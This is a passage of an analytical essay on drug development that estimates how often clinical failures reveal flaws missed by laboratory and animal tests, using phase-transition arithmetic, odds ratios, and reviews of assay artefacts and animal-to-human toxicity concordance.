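The table shows the estimated share of clinical stops caused by flaws that earlier tests missed. None of the studies includes this calculation, and several of the inputs are judgements.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in Phase II or later attributed to efficacy or safety | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Share of those that were really sound candidates | 20% | 10% | 5% |
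| Share of the other stops that hide a flaw | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| **Stops in Phase II or later that show a flaw** | **56%** | **74%** | **88%** |
| Stops in Phase I that show a flaw (assumed) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **All clinical stops that show a flaw** | **48%** | **67%** | **84%** |

In the middle column, for example, 90% of the 76% were flawed, as were a quarter of the remaining 24%, which gives a total of 74%. The last row weights Phase I at 52% and the later stages at 48%, which are their shares of all failures at BIO's rates. The first row uses only failures with a known reason, on the assumption that unexplained failures resemble them. If none of the unexplained failures in the 2008–2010 count involved a flaw, the lowest estimate would fall from 48% to about 42%.

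The Phase I row has the weakest evidence. Hwang and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to early failures, and published data on those are scarce. In *Unveiling the Promise*, a review of pancreatic cancer trials, only 13 of 159 Phase I trials that had stopped early or had an unknown status had posted results. *Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials* gives interim results and side effects as the main reasons for ending Phase I trials early, which suggests that a high share of the stopped programmes were flawed, but it covers only 50 terminated trials across all phases. The share could be lower, because companies can drop a Phase I programme cheaply when a competitor gets ahead.

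A reasonable range for the share of clinical failures that reveal a missed flaw is therefore 50% to 85%, with a best guess of about two thirds. At BIO's rates, 921 of every 1,000 programmes fail, and about 440 to 770 of those would be flawed candidates that had passed the earlier tests. Uncertainty about Phase I alone moves the estimate by 21 percentage points, more than the uncertainty about all the later phases combined.

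## Calculating how many flawed candidates each stage passes

No database records the miss rate of any stage, and the reasons programmes stopped aren't enough to calculate it. Researchers have to estimate it from the phase-transition rates and some assumptions.

### One equation with three unknowns

Let b be the base rate, s the pass rate of sound candidates and m the miss rate. Sound candidates make up a fraction b of those entering a stage, and they pass at rate s. Flawed candidates make up the remaining 1 − b, and they pass at rate m. The transition rate T is therefore

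T = b·s + (1 − b)·m

Databases record T, but nobody knows b or s, because a candidate doesn't arrive labelled as sound or flawed. Many combinations of b, s and m give the same T. All the rows below produce the 28.9% that BIO reports for Phase II:

| Base rate (b) | Pass rate of sound candidates (s) | Miss rate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 27.8% |
| 15% | 80% | 19.9% |
| 15% | 100% | 16.4% |
| 25% | 80% | 11.9% |
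| 28.9% | 100% | 0% |

Phase II misses more than a quarter of the flawed candidates in the top row and makes no errors in the bottom row. Knowing only that 28.9% of programmes moved on is not enough to tell which row is correct.

If a test passes sound candidates at least as often as flawed ones, the miss rate, m, can't be higher than T, because T is a weighted average of s and m. At BIO's rates, that means m is at most 52.0% in Phase I, 28.9% in Phase II and 57.8% in Phase III.

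The miss rate is close to this limit when sound candidates are rare. If 99% of the candidates entering a stage are flawed, the sound ones hardly affect the average, and m is almost equal to T.

### Following 1,000 programmes

Later stages provide some of the missing information by exposing flaws in candidates that earlier stages passed. To estimate how many, we start with 1,000 programmes entering Phase I and apply BIO's four rates (52.0%, 28.9% and 57.8% for Phases I to III, and 90.6% for regulatory review). We treat the approved drugs as the sound ones and assume for now that no stage ever stops a sound candidate. The numbers below are calculated from unrounded figures, so some columns are off by one.

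| | Enter Phase I | Leave Phase I | Leave Phase II | Leave Phase III | Win approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 520 | 150 | 87 | 79 |
| Sound | 79 | 79 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Flawed | 921 | 441 | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| Flawed share | 92% | 85% | 48% | 9% | 0% |

Phase I passes 441 of 921 flawed candidates, a miss rate of 48%. Phase II passes 72 of 441, or 16%, and Phase III passes 8 of 72, or 11%.

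Phase II catches 84% of the flawed candidates that reach it, but about 48% of the candidates that pass are flawed, because flawed candidates entering the stage outnumber sound ones by more than five to one. So even though the trial is a good test, a drug that passes it has roughly even odds of being sound.

More recent data hardly change this. With Norstella's rates for 2014–2023, the miss rates are 43%, 16% and 9%, and 49% of candidates leaving Phase II are flawed. The lower miss rate for Phase I may not mean that Phase I trials got better at finding flaws. The calculation assumes that every stopped candidate was flawed, so dropping more programmes for any reason lowers the miss rate.

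The counting method affects the results more than the years the data cover. Wong and colleagues' path-by-path rates, which include inferred passes, give miss rates of about 58% in Phase I and 28% in Phase II (using the corrected Phase II rate). At those rates, 41% of the candidates that pass Phase II are flawed.

### When trials also stop sound candidates

No real trial passes every sound candidate. If each phase passes 80% of them and regulators approve all the sound ones they see, then about 154 sound candidates (79 / 0.8³) must have entered Phase I to produce the 79 approved drugs. Companies would have dropped the other 75.

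| | No sound candidate lost | 80% of sound candidates pass each phase |
|---|---|---|
| Sound candidates entering Phase I | 79 | 154 |
| Miss rate, Phase I | 48% | 47% |
| Miss rate, Phase II | 16% | 13% |
| Miss rate, Phase III | 11% | 16% |
| Flawed share entering Phase I | 92% | 85% |
| Flawed share leaving Phase I | 85% | 76% |
| Flawed share leaving Phase II | 48% | 35% |
| Flawed share leaving Phase III | 9% | 9% |

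The base rate nearly doubles and the flawed share after Phase II drops by 13 percentage points, but the miss rates in Phases I and II barely move. To see why, note that if approved drugs are sound, every flawed candidate is eventually stopped somewhere. A stage's miss rate is then

m = flawed candidates stopped later / flawed candidates stopped at this stage or later

If some of the stopped candidates were sound, both the top and the bottom of this fraction shrink. The result changes only if the share of stopped candidates that are sound differs between stages. In this example, that share is about 7% in Phase I (31 of 480) and Phase II (25 of 370), but nearly a third in Phase III (20 of 63).

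This makes the Phase III estimate the least reliable of the three. If each phase passes only 60% of sound candidates, the Phase III miss rate rises to 43%. Below about 55%, fewer flawed candidates would enter Phase III than regulators later reject, which is impossible. The Phase III estimate is also the most sensitive to the assumption that approved drugs are sound. If a tenth of approved drugs were flawed and no sound candidate were lost, the Phase III miss rate would be 20% instead of 11%.

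The same fraction can account for programmes that stopped because of money or a change of strategy. The previous section's best guess was that 60% of Phase I stops and 74% of later stops reveal a flaw. If all the other stopped candidates were sound, the 74% appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction for Phases II and III and cancels, so their miss rates stay at 16% and 11%. The Phase I miss rate rises to 53%. Across the plausible range for the share of Phase I stops that reveal a flaw, the Phase I miss rate runs from 63% (if the share is 40%) to 46% (if it is 80%).

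The flawed share depends more on what happened to those programmes. On the same assumption, it falls to 35% after Phase II. But that assumption implies that 385 of the original 1,000 candidates were sound, almost five times as many as win approval. That is surely too many, since some of the drugs that companies dropped for business reasons would have failed later anyway.

So about half of flawed candidates get through Phase I, and between an eighth and a quarter get through Phase II. For Phase III, 11% to 16% is a reasonable estimate only if trials rarely reject good drugs.

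### The odds form

Scannell and Bosley describe the same process with ratios, which makes the stages easier to compare. They start with A candidates that regulators would approve after full testing and U candidates that regulators would not, and track the ratio A/U from stage to stage.

The ratio changes in a simple way. After one stage, a fraction b·s of the original candidates are sound and have passed, and a fraction (1 − b)·m are flawed and have passed. Dividing the first by the second gives

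odds after the stage = [b / (1 − b)] × (s / m)

The term in square brackets is the ratio of sound to flawed candidates before the stage. Each stage therefore multiplies the odds by s/m, and three stages in a row multiply them by

(s₁ / m₁) × (s₂ / m₂) × (s₃ / m₃)

In the cohort that loses no sound candidates, the odds start at 1 to 11.7. Phase I multiplies them by 2.1, Phase II by 6.2 and Phase III by 8.8:

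| | Odds, sound to flawed |
|---|---|
| Entering Phase I | 1 to 11.7 |
| Leaving Phase I | 1 to 5.6 |
| Leaving Phase II | 1.1 to 1 |
| Leaving Phase III | 9.6 to 1 |

If each phase passes 80% of sound candidates, the odds that a candidate is sound start at 1 to 5.5, and the multipliers for Phases I, II and III are 1.7, 6.1 and 5.1. In both versions, Phase I separates sound from flawed candidates the least, as expected, because it mainly tests whether people can tolerate the drug. The Phase II multiplier is almost the same in both.

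The formula no longer includes the transition rate, so a strict test isn't necessarily informative. If a company rejected half its candidates by coin toss, s and m would both be 50% and the odds wouldn't change. A test that rejects only 10% of candidates can be more useful, provided it rejects mostly flawed ones.

The formula also shows which changes improve the odds most. Raising s from 80% to 100% multiplies the odds by only 1.25, while cutting m from 10% to 5% doubles them. Cutting m from 50% to 45% removes just as many flawed candidates per hundred tested but improves the odds by only 11%. Starting with a better set of candidates helps as much as using a better test, because doubling A/U at the start doubles it at the end.

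The values of s and m for each stage have to describe the candidates that reach that stage. Rates measured for each test in isolation would give the wrong result if the tests tend to miss the same flaws.

### A model of the preclinical stage

If the odds are around 1 to 12 when candidates enter Phase I, how much did laboratory and animal tests improve them? Hingorani and colleagues try to estimate this from the numbers of genes and diseases. Almost all drugs work by changing what a protein does, and a protein is a useful target only if it helps cause the disease. In their model, they therefore consider pairings of one protein with one disease, and call a pairing causal if the protein helps cause that disease.

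They assume 20,000 genes that each encode one protein, 10,000 diseases and an average of 100 causal genes per disease. One pairing in 200 is then causal. For a single disease, the calculation goes like this:

1. Of the 20,000 possible pairings, 100 are causal and 19,900 are not.
2. An experiment with 80% power detects 80 of the 100 causal pairings.
3. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also wrongly declares 995 of the 19,900 others to be causal.
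4. Of the 1,075 positive results, 995 are wrong, which is 92.6%.

In odds form, the starting odds of a sound candidate to a flawed one are 1 to 199. Passing the experiment multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16, to give about 1 to 12. Even with a miss rate of 5%, more than 90% of the candidates that pass are flawed.

Hingorani and colleagues point out that 92.6% is close to the actual failure rate of drug development, about 96% by their estimate from the preclinical stage onwards. The match is weaker support for the calculation than it appears, because nobody knows how many genes cause a typical disease. The calculation assumes 100, but the flawed share would be 54% with 1,000 genes and 99.2% with 10. It also assumes that scientists pick proteins at random. If they pick from all genes and need a protein that a drug can act on (one gene in five, in the model), only one pairing in 1,000 qualifies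 and the flawed share is 98.4%.

### Working backwards from success rates

Hingorani and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse, using published success rates of 40% for preclinical development and 10% for clinical development. Clinical development is the easier place to begin. They treat it as one large test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, so the transition-rate equation becomes

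0.10 = 0.80b + 0.05(1 − b)

This gives b = 0.067. Only 6.7% of the candidates entering human trials have the right target, and 93.3% do not.

They then apply the equation to the preclinical stage. If 40% of programmes pass and 6.7% of those are sound, then 2.7% of all starting programmes are sound and pass. With 80% power, 3.3% must have been sound at the start, which leaves 96.7% flawed. Flawed programmes that pass make up 37.3% of the starting total, so the miss rate is 37.3% divided by 96.7%, or 38.6%.

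That is nearly eight times the 5% assumed in the first calculation, yet the two flawed shares are almost identical at 92.6% and 93.3%. The first calculation combines very poor candidates with a good test. In the second, the candidates are nearly seven times better, but the test is much worse and multiplies the odds by only about 2. The similar flawed shares therefore can't show which description of preclinical testing is right. The 93.3% follows from the 10% clinical success rate and the assumed properties of clinical trials, without any preclinical data.

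The estimate that 93.3% of candidates entering trials are flawed holds up fairly well when the assumptions change. It treats all of clinical development as a single test with a 5% false positive rate, which is too lenient and would mean that 47% of approved drugs had the wrong target. Hingorani and colleagues do raise the possibility that a large proportion of clinical successes are false, but an inert drug has only about a six in 10,000 chance of passing two large trials. Using that rate instead of 5%, with power still at 80%, lowers the share of approved drugs with the wrong target to below 1%, but the flawed share entering trials falls only to 88%.

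There is also some outside evidence on the base rates. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched 769 diseases with 19,338 genes and found genetic evidence linking gene and disease for 0.69% of the possible pairs. Among pairs for which a company had taken a drug to Phase I or beyond, the figure was 6.9%. These figures are close to the model's 0.5% and 6.7%, but they measure something different. Many proteins that cause a disease have no known genetic link to it, and many genetic links never lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, the paper counted 217 genes that large genetic surveys had linked to the disease before 2020. Only one of these was the target of an approved drug and lacked stronger evidence from inherited forms of diabetes.

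The tenfold difference between 0.69% and 6.9% shows that companies are far better than chance at choosing what to test in people, but it can't show how much of this comes from picking good targets and how much from rejecting bad ones in the laboratory.

### Is a wrong target the only cause of failure?

In their model, Hingorani and colleagues assume that every clinical failure is due to a wrong target, although they attribute only about two in three late-stage failures to this cause in the same paper.

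Large surveys that look for links between genes and disease use a threshold with a false positive rate of only 5 in 100 million. According to the model, choosing drug targets this way would remove nearly all the wrong ones and raise clinical success to about 80%, the assumed power of the trials. We can compare this prediction with experience.

Real programmes with genetic support succeed much more often than others, but still far less than 80% of the time. Minikel and colleagues found that they were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval. Combined with BIO's average of 7.9%, this would put their success rate a little under 20%. For targets linked to single-gene disorders, where scientists can usually be confident about which gene is responsible, the ratio was 3.7, giving a success rate of about a quarter. These figures are rough because the two datasets count programmes differently.

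Part of the shortfall comes from the genetic evidence. A survey may identify a stretch of DNA that contains several genes, so researchers have to guess which one matters. Minikel and colleagues also couldn't account for whether a drug should block or boost a protein, so some of their supported programmes may have pushed the right target in the wrong direction. But it is hard to believe that these problems explain the whole gap between 80% and 25%, particularly for single-gene disorders. Many drugs aimed at the right target must fail for other reasons.

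*ct-validation*, which presents open software for repeating this kind of comparison, describes the 2.6 estimate as hard to reproduce because it depends on proprietary data. Researchers also discovered most of the genetic links only after the programmes had begun, so a review of earlier analyses of the same kind, *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, considers it unclear how much genetic evidence would help a company that used it from the start. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, offer some reassurance by finding that links to single-gene disorders also predicted later successes.

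The pattern across phases does support a weaker version of the assumption. Minikel and colleagues found that, in most disease areas, genetic support made the most difference in Phases II and III, where researchers test whether a drug works, and the least in Phase I. We would expect this if wrong targets cause many of the efficacy failures and few of the others.

Dropping the assumption changes the estimate of wrong targets considerably. If a candidate with the right target had only a 25% chance of getting through trials, instead of 80%, the reverse calculation would give

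0.10 = 0.25b + 0.05(1 − b)

and b would be 25%. The share of candidates with the wrong target would then be 75%, not 93%. The flawed share might hardly change, however, because a toxic drug aimed at the right target is still a flawed candidate. So 93% is a plausible estimate of how many candidates entering human trials are flawed, and probably too high as an estimate of how many have the wrong target.

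The authors had some stake in the answer. The paper's affiliations include BenevolentAI, a London company that uses machine learning to find drug targets, and the team had helped design a commercial genetic test for the same purpose. A model in which every failure comes from choosing the wrong target makes choosing targets look as valuable as possible. The authors' stake doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason to be sceptical of the one assumption that favours their field.

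### The candidates nobody tried in people

Clinical data alone can't establish the miss rate of preclinical tests, because that rate depends on how many of the rejected candidates were sound, and clinical data don't cover rejected candidates.

Take 1,000 candidates entering preclinical development. If 40% pass, 400 go on to human trials, and at BIO's rates about 32 of those win approval. Treating the approved drugs as the sound ones again, preclinical tests let through 368 flawed candidates. To calculate the miss rate, we have to divide 368 by the total number of flawed candidates, including those among the 600 rejected. The table shows how the answer depends on how many of the 600 were sound:

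| Sound candidates among the 600 rejected | Miss rate (m) | Pass rate of sound candidates (s) | Multiplier (s/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 100% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 39% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 47 | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| 200 | 48% | 14% | 0.3 |

Every row fits the clinical data equally well. The miss rate could in principle be higher than in the last row, and would reach 100% if all 600 rejected candidates had been sound.

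Nobody thinks animal tests are worse than a lottery. If they are at least as good, the miss rate must lie between 38% and 40%, because sound candidates are rare and the miss rate is therefore close to the transition rate. This narrow range isn't much use, because it includes both tests that multiply the odds that a candidate is sound by 2.6 and tests that do nothing. The value of preclinical testing depends on whether a few dozen sound candidates are among the 600 rejected, which clinical trials can't show.

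The 38–40% is also an average over the whole preclinical stage. It can't be divided among individual assays, and it leaves out the thousands of molecules that chemists discard before a programme formally begins.

Banks have a similar problem when they evaluate their lending rules. They know which of their borrowers defaulted, but not how many of the people they turned down would have repaid. A bank can find out by lending to a few rejected applicants chosen at random. A drug company can't ethically give people molecules that damaged dogs' livers, and it has little reason to pay for a trial of a molecule that had no effect in mice.

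A partial solution is to run drugs whose effects in people are already known through the laboratory tests. Scannell and Bosley recommend assembling standard collections of drugs and other well-studied molecules for this, one disease area at a time. They acknowledge that nobody can put a large number of candidates through several laboratory models and then through human trials, and that by the time a disease has enough successful drugs to calibrate a test, there is less reason to calibrate it. The known drugs are also a skewed sample, since most reached people only because they had passed the animal tests of their day.

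Genetic evidence can also tell us about rejected candidates, because people carry natural variants of a protein's gene whether or not any company has tested a drug against that protein. This allowed Minikel and colleagues to include programmes that never reached human trials. For metabolic diseases, programmes with genetic support were 1.38 times as likely as others to move from preclinical work into Phase I (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.54). This ratio would equal s/m if genetic support were a perfect sign of a sound candidate. Because it isn't, s/m is probably higher. Minikel and colleagues suggest that laboratory and animal models may be better for metabolic diseases than for others.

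## What laboratory and animal tests fail to detect

Clinical success rates show little about how flawed drug candidates pass the earlier laboratory and animal tests. But chemists and toxicologists have examined those tests one by one, and they understand many of the ways the tests miss flaws fairly well.

### Molecules that only appear to bind

In a typical early assay, chemists mix a molecule with the target protein and measure a signal, such as a glow, that changes when the molecule blocks the protein. Anything else that changes the signal looks like a success. According to *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery*, fluorescent molecules, impurities in the sample, and molecules that react chemically with many proteins can all do this.

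The most common cause of false positives is clumping, in which some molecules gather in water into particles with a radius of 50 to more than 500 nanometres. Proteins stick to these particles and stop working, even if the molecule doesn't specifically fit them. *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* gives the example of clotrimazole, an antifungal drug that can block three unrelated enzymes this way. The clumps can also disturb signalling in living cells, so a follow-up test in cells may give the same false positive.

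A little detergent breaks up the clumps, so molecules that block an enzyme only by clumping lose their effect. *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors* reports 27 confirmed molecules that blocked an enzyme of the COVID-19 virus, but only five kept their strength in a second test with detergent. Some of the other 22 may still be real inhibitors, because the second test also contained 20 times as much ATP, the enzyme's fuel, which can push out molecules that bind in the same place. *High-throughput screening to discover inhibitors of the CarD·RNA polymerase protein–protein interaction* reports that all eight remaining hits from a screen for tuberculosis drugs formed clumps.

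Real hits are so rare that false ones can outnumber them, but chemists can catch most of the false ones with little effort by adding detergent, checking whether the solution scatters light, or repeating the measurement with a different kind of assay. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* used the first two checks. Not everyone runs such checks, and in *Evaluating Known Zika Virus NS2B-NS3 Protease Inhibitor Scaffolds via In Silico Screening* the apparent activity of molecules related to published leads came from the molecules clumping together. False hits probably explain few clinical failures, though, because a candidate has to pass many other tests before it reaches people.

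### What cells in a dish leave out

Tests in living cells come closer to the body, but the cells live in very unnatural conditions. In *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, Jackson, Racz and colleagues (2023) point out that the cells grow on plastic, with an artificial supply of oxygen and nutrients, altered hormone levels and sometimes antibiotics. A molecule that blocks an enzyme in a dish can probably do so in a patient too, but the test is much less reliable for predicting how the rest of the body's chemistry will respond. Jackson and colleagues argue that this wider chemistry is what goes wrong in most diseases.

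Laboratory tests lack a liver, whose enzymes may destroy a drug or turn it into something toxic, and animals' liver enzymes differ from ours. According to a review by the National Academies, rats and people absorb drugs through the intestine at similar rates, but the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream correlates only moderately between them, at 0.55. At that correlation, results in rats account for about 30% of the variation between drugs in people.

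Most cell lines are also tested without an immune system. In March 2006, researchers gave healthy volunteers the first dose of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. It caused cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous surge of immune signals, according to a report on *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. Tests on cells could not have revealed this reaction without the right immune cells present, and monkeys had tolerated the antibody.

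Cell tests can also mislead researchers about why a molecule works. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that the average drug acts on 6.3 proteins. A molecule may therefore kill cancer cells by acting on a protein its designers never considered, while they take the result as proof that they chose a good target.

### Animals with an imitation of the disease

Laboratory animals rarely get the human disease a drug is meant to treat, so researchers have to create something similar. To imitate a stroke, they block an artery in the brain of a healthy young rat. To imitate multiple sclerosis, they provoke a mouse's immune system into attacking the insulation around its nerves. The animals develop many of the same symptoms as patients, but from a cause the researchers supplied. A drug that counteracts this artificial cause will look effective in the animals but may do nothing for a patient whose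 illness developed differently over decades.

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) gives many examples of mismatches between animal studies and human trials. The stroke drug NXY-059 was very promising in animals but failed in people. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after an average of about 9.5 minutes, and patients after 19.4 minutes. A virus designed to attack tumours produced regression rates of 80% to 100% in animals but only 0% to 24% in people.

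Animal tests miss some flaws because the experiments are done badly. Many animal researchers don't assign animals to treatments at random, or they know which animals got the drug when they judge the results. One review of 37 stroke treatments found that the benefit shrank from animal studies to early human trials, and again in Phase III. The reviewers blamed weak animal experiments, differences in study design and trials that were too small. Better experiments would remove these errors, but a young rat's arteries would still differ from an old person's.

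Ineichen and colleagues also counted how many treatments reached patients. They used 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old, 50% had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval.

The popular 5% figure covers all the treatments tested in animals, whether or not they worked there. *The 5% Problem*, an article arguing for methods that don't use animals, wrongly describes it as the success rate of treatments that succeed in animals. Half of the treatments never reached a human study, so nobody knows whether they would have worked in people. Of the 281 treatments, 166 were for circulatory diseases, and only 1% of those won approval, compared with about 10% of the rest.

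Ineichen and colleagues also report a much more encouraging number, an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and people. For each of 62 treatments, they compared the proportion of positive human studies with the proportion of positive animal studies, and the average ratio was 0.86. This is not the share of treatments on which animal and human studies agreed. Most studies of both kinds were positive (79% in animals and 62% in people, though only half of the randomised trials), so the ratio would be high even if animal results gave no clue about which treatments work.

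*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed a narrower group, 1,257 rodent studies of sudden injuries, of which 20% led to human trials. Of the 83 drug treatments whose outcomes the reviewers could classify, regulators had approved three as new drugs for the use tested in the rodents and another 29, including old drugs such as statins, for some other use. Neither review gives a miss rate for animal disease models, because neither counts the ineffective treatments that the animal tests correctly exposed.

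### Wrong molecule or wrong target

A drug candidate can fail to help patients for two reasons. The molecule may not do what its designers intended, perhaps because it binds too weakly or never reaches the right tissue. Or it may do what they intended, but the disease doesn't respond because they chose the wrong target.

The heart tablet from the first section is meant to lower a harmful blood fat. If the fat level doesn't fall, the molecule or the dose is probably wrong. If the fat falls by as much as the chemists hoped but patients have just as many heart attacks, the target is probably wrong, and a purer, stronger or longer-lasting tablet won't help.

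The early tests are much better at exposing wrong molecules:

| Test | Can it reveal a wrong molecule? | Can it reveal a wrong target? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding assay | Yes, if the molecule doesn't bind and chemists rule out artefacts | No |
| Test in living cells | Yes, if the molecule can't enter cells or block the protein there | Only if the cells reproduce the relevant part of the disease |
| Animal disease model | Yes, if too little of the drug reaches the target | Only if the animal's disease has the same cause as the patient's |
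| Animal safety study | Yes, if the molecule damages organs | Only if blocking the target is itself harmful |

Wrong targets tend to go undetected until a trial measures the disease in patients, although human genetic evidence can sometimes reveal them earlier. Some are chosen because the original laboratory finding was false. Drug companies have often failed to reproduce such findings, as Steckler (2015) describes in *Preclinical data reproducibility for R&D*. Hingorani and colleagues estimate that 93% of candidates entering trials have the wrong target. That is probably too high, but even a much lower figure would mean that early testing has a major weakness.

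A failed trial doesn't always show whether the flaw was in the molecule or in the choice of target. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure whether the drug reached and blocked its target in patients. Without that measurement, a company might give up on a good target because of one bad molecule, or spend years designing new molecules for a target that plays no role in the disease.

Harm can also come from a drug's intended action rather than from the particular molecule. Olson, Betton and colleagues surveyed drug companies for *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (2000) and found that the intended action caused 35% of the serious toxicities first seen in Phase I and 43% of those first seen in Phase III. Another molecule with the same action would probably carry much of the same risk.

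### How often animal and human toxicity match

Olson and colleagues mainly wanted to know how often animal tests had predicted human toxicities. Twelve companies supplied data on 221 toxicities from 150 compounds tested in people. Each toxicity was serious enough to end development, limit the dose, require doctors to monitor drug levels or restrict who could take the drug. Company toxicologists then checked whether the compound had damaged the same organ system in animals.

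Animal tests matched 71% of the human toxicities. Non-rodents, mostly dogs, matched 63% on their own, and rodents matched 43%. The tests matched blood, gut and heart problems best and skin problems worst. When animals did show a matching toxicity, 94% of the signs appeared within a month of dosing. The match was better for toxicities that first appeared in Phase I (75%) than for those that first appeared in Phase II (58%) or Phase III (52%).

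The 71% is the sensitivity of animal tests, meaning the share of human harms that also appeared in the animals. The tests missed the other 29% of harms in this group. Judging a test also requires its specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. If every drug damaged every organ in rats, rat tests would have a sensitivity of 100% but couldn't distinguish harmful drugs from safe ones. Olson and colleagues could not calculate specificity because they collected only cases in which people had been harmed.

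Cancer tests show that sensitivity alone can be misleading. *Animal to human translation*, a review of animal-human comparisons, describes 287 drug ingredients that researchers tested in rodents. The tests detected 73% of the ingredients that cause cancer in people, but 161 of the 287 tested positive, and only 20% of those were human carcinogens. Picking 161 ingredients at random would have detected about 56% of the human carcinogens.

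In *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, Monticello and colleagues (2017) used drug company data to compare animal results with Phase I observations for 182 molecules, organ system by organ system. Animals had shown harm in 48% of the cases where people did (sensitivity), and no harm in 84% of the cases where people showed none (specificity). When animals showed harm, people did too in 43% of cases, and when animals showed none, people showed none in 86%.

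These four figures imply that people showed harm in about 20% of all cases. For 1,000 cases, the results would be roughly:

| | Harm in people | No harm in people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No harm in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the table, a clean animal result raised the chance of no harm in people only from 80% to 86% or 87%, and more than half of the human harms occurred where animal tests had shown no toxicity. These figures don't support Monticello and colleagues' conclusion that a lack of toxicity in animals strongly predicts a lack of toxicity in the clinic.

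Bailey and Balls (2019), in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, made much the same criticism. They prefer likelihood ratios, which multiply odds, as s/m did in the previous section, and so don't depend on how common harm is. In the table, a clean animal result multiplies the odds that a drug is harmless by 0.84/0.52, or about 1.6. A sign of harm in animals multiplies the odds that the drug is harmful by 0.48/0.16, or 3.

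Both sides have an interest in the answer. Monticello and colleagues worked mostly for drug companies, and Bailey worked for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments. Bailey and Balls are right about the statistics, but they go too far when they say that a clean result in animals provides "essentially no insight" into human safety. Such a result is weak evidence, but it has some value. In their own earlier data, it raised a 70% chance of safety to 74%, and with Monticello and colleagues' figures, it would raise the same 70% to 79%.

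The two datasets don't show whether the true miss rate is nearer to 29% or 52%, because Olson and colleagues counted only serious harms from all phases of development, while Monticello and colleagues compared organ-level findings in Phase I. Other counts vary too. *Animal to human translation* cites a Japanese study in which animal data could have predicted 48% of 1,256 adverse reactions. *Human Tissue in the Evaluation of Safety and Efficacy of New Medicines* reports that 49% to 60% of drugs with evidence of liver toxicity in people were similarly toxic in rodents.

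Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, examined 7,565 drugs, far more than any earlier study. How well an animal finding predicted the same harm in people depended greatly on the type of harm. For conventional small-molecule drugs, a finding of constipation in animals multiplied the odds of constipation in people by 21.5, and a shortage of certain white blood cells multiplied the odds of the same problem by 16. But a finding of "hepatotoxicity", a broad label that covers many kinds of liver damage, multiplied the odds by only 2.2. For most types of harm, the absence of a finding in animals barely changed the odds.

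That last result needs some caution because Liu and Fan, who work at Johnson & Johnson, included only drugs with at least one recorded adverse event in both animals and people. This excluded drugs with no recorded adverse events in animals. They also had to treat unreported effects as absent. Still, their conclusion agrees with that of *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals*, an earlier study of 3,290 approved drugs.

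Skin reactions show why positive and negative animal results need separate treatment. A rash in animals is a strong warning, but its absence offers little reassurance. Liu and Fan found that a rash in animals multiplied the odds of a rash in people by about 20, yet animal tests missed most of the skin reactions in Olson and colleagues' survey.

Animal tests miss some side effects for simple reasons. Animals can't report low mood or a headache, and psychiatric problems make up less than 1% of recorded animal findings, compared with 5.4% of human findings, for small-molecule drugs. Laboratory animals are usually young, healthy and genetically similar, and they don't take other medicines. Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, had a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry, so rodent studies could not have found it.

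Rare harms are even harder to detect. Olson and colleagues cite two reviews of drugs withdrawn from sale because of severe toxicity. In one, animal data could have predicted 4 of 24 cases, and in the other, animals had shown a corresponding effect for 6 of 114 toxicities.

### Dangerous compounds that never reach people

Defenders of animal testing reasonably reply that nearly all these figures come from compounds that companies had already judged safe enough to give to people. Suppose a company tests 300 dangerous compounds in animals and drops 250 of them because the studies expose the danger. The other 50 go on to harm volunteers. If we looked only at compounds tested in people, we would conclude that animal studies detect none of the dangerous ones, when they detected 83%.

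The real selection is less extreme, because companies often continue with a compound that harmed animals at high doses and give people much lower doses. Still, sensitivity measured only in compounds that reached people is probably lower than sensitivity among all the compounds tested in animals.

*Current nonclinical testing paradigms in support of safe clinical trials* (2017) reports that companies discard many compounds for safety reasons before human trials, partly based on computer models and cell tests. Serious injuries in first human trials are rare. Bailey and Balls reply that the rarity of injuries proves little, since these trials involve few people, small doses and close monitoring. That is true, but researchers rely on animal studies to decide how small the doses should be. A study can help them choose a safe first dose even if it fails to predict which organ the drug will damage.

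The evidence for this benefit is thin for such an old practice. Greaves, Williams and Eve (2004) defend animal studies in *First dose of potential new medicines to humans*, but concede that the guidelines rest on little critical scientific evidence. The protection also sometimes fails, as it did with BIA 10-2474, which killed a healthy volunteer in France in 2016, and with TGN1412.

Animal tests seem very likely to keep many fast-acting poisons away from volunteers, though nobody can count them without testing the rejected compounds in people. But screening for toxicity doesn't make animal disease models any better at predicting whether a drug will work, and lack of efficacy is the most common reason for late failure.

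### Human cells instead of animals

One proposed replacement is the organ chip, a small device with channels lined with living human cells. Fluid flows through the channels as blood would, providing some of the conditions missing from an ordinary dish. Other human-cell systems include organoids, tiny clusters of cells that grow into something like a miniature organ.

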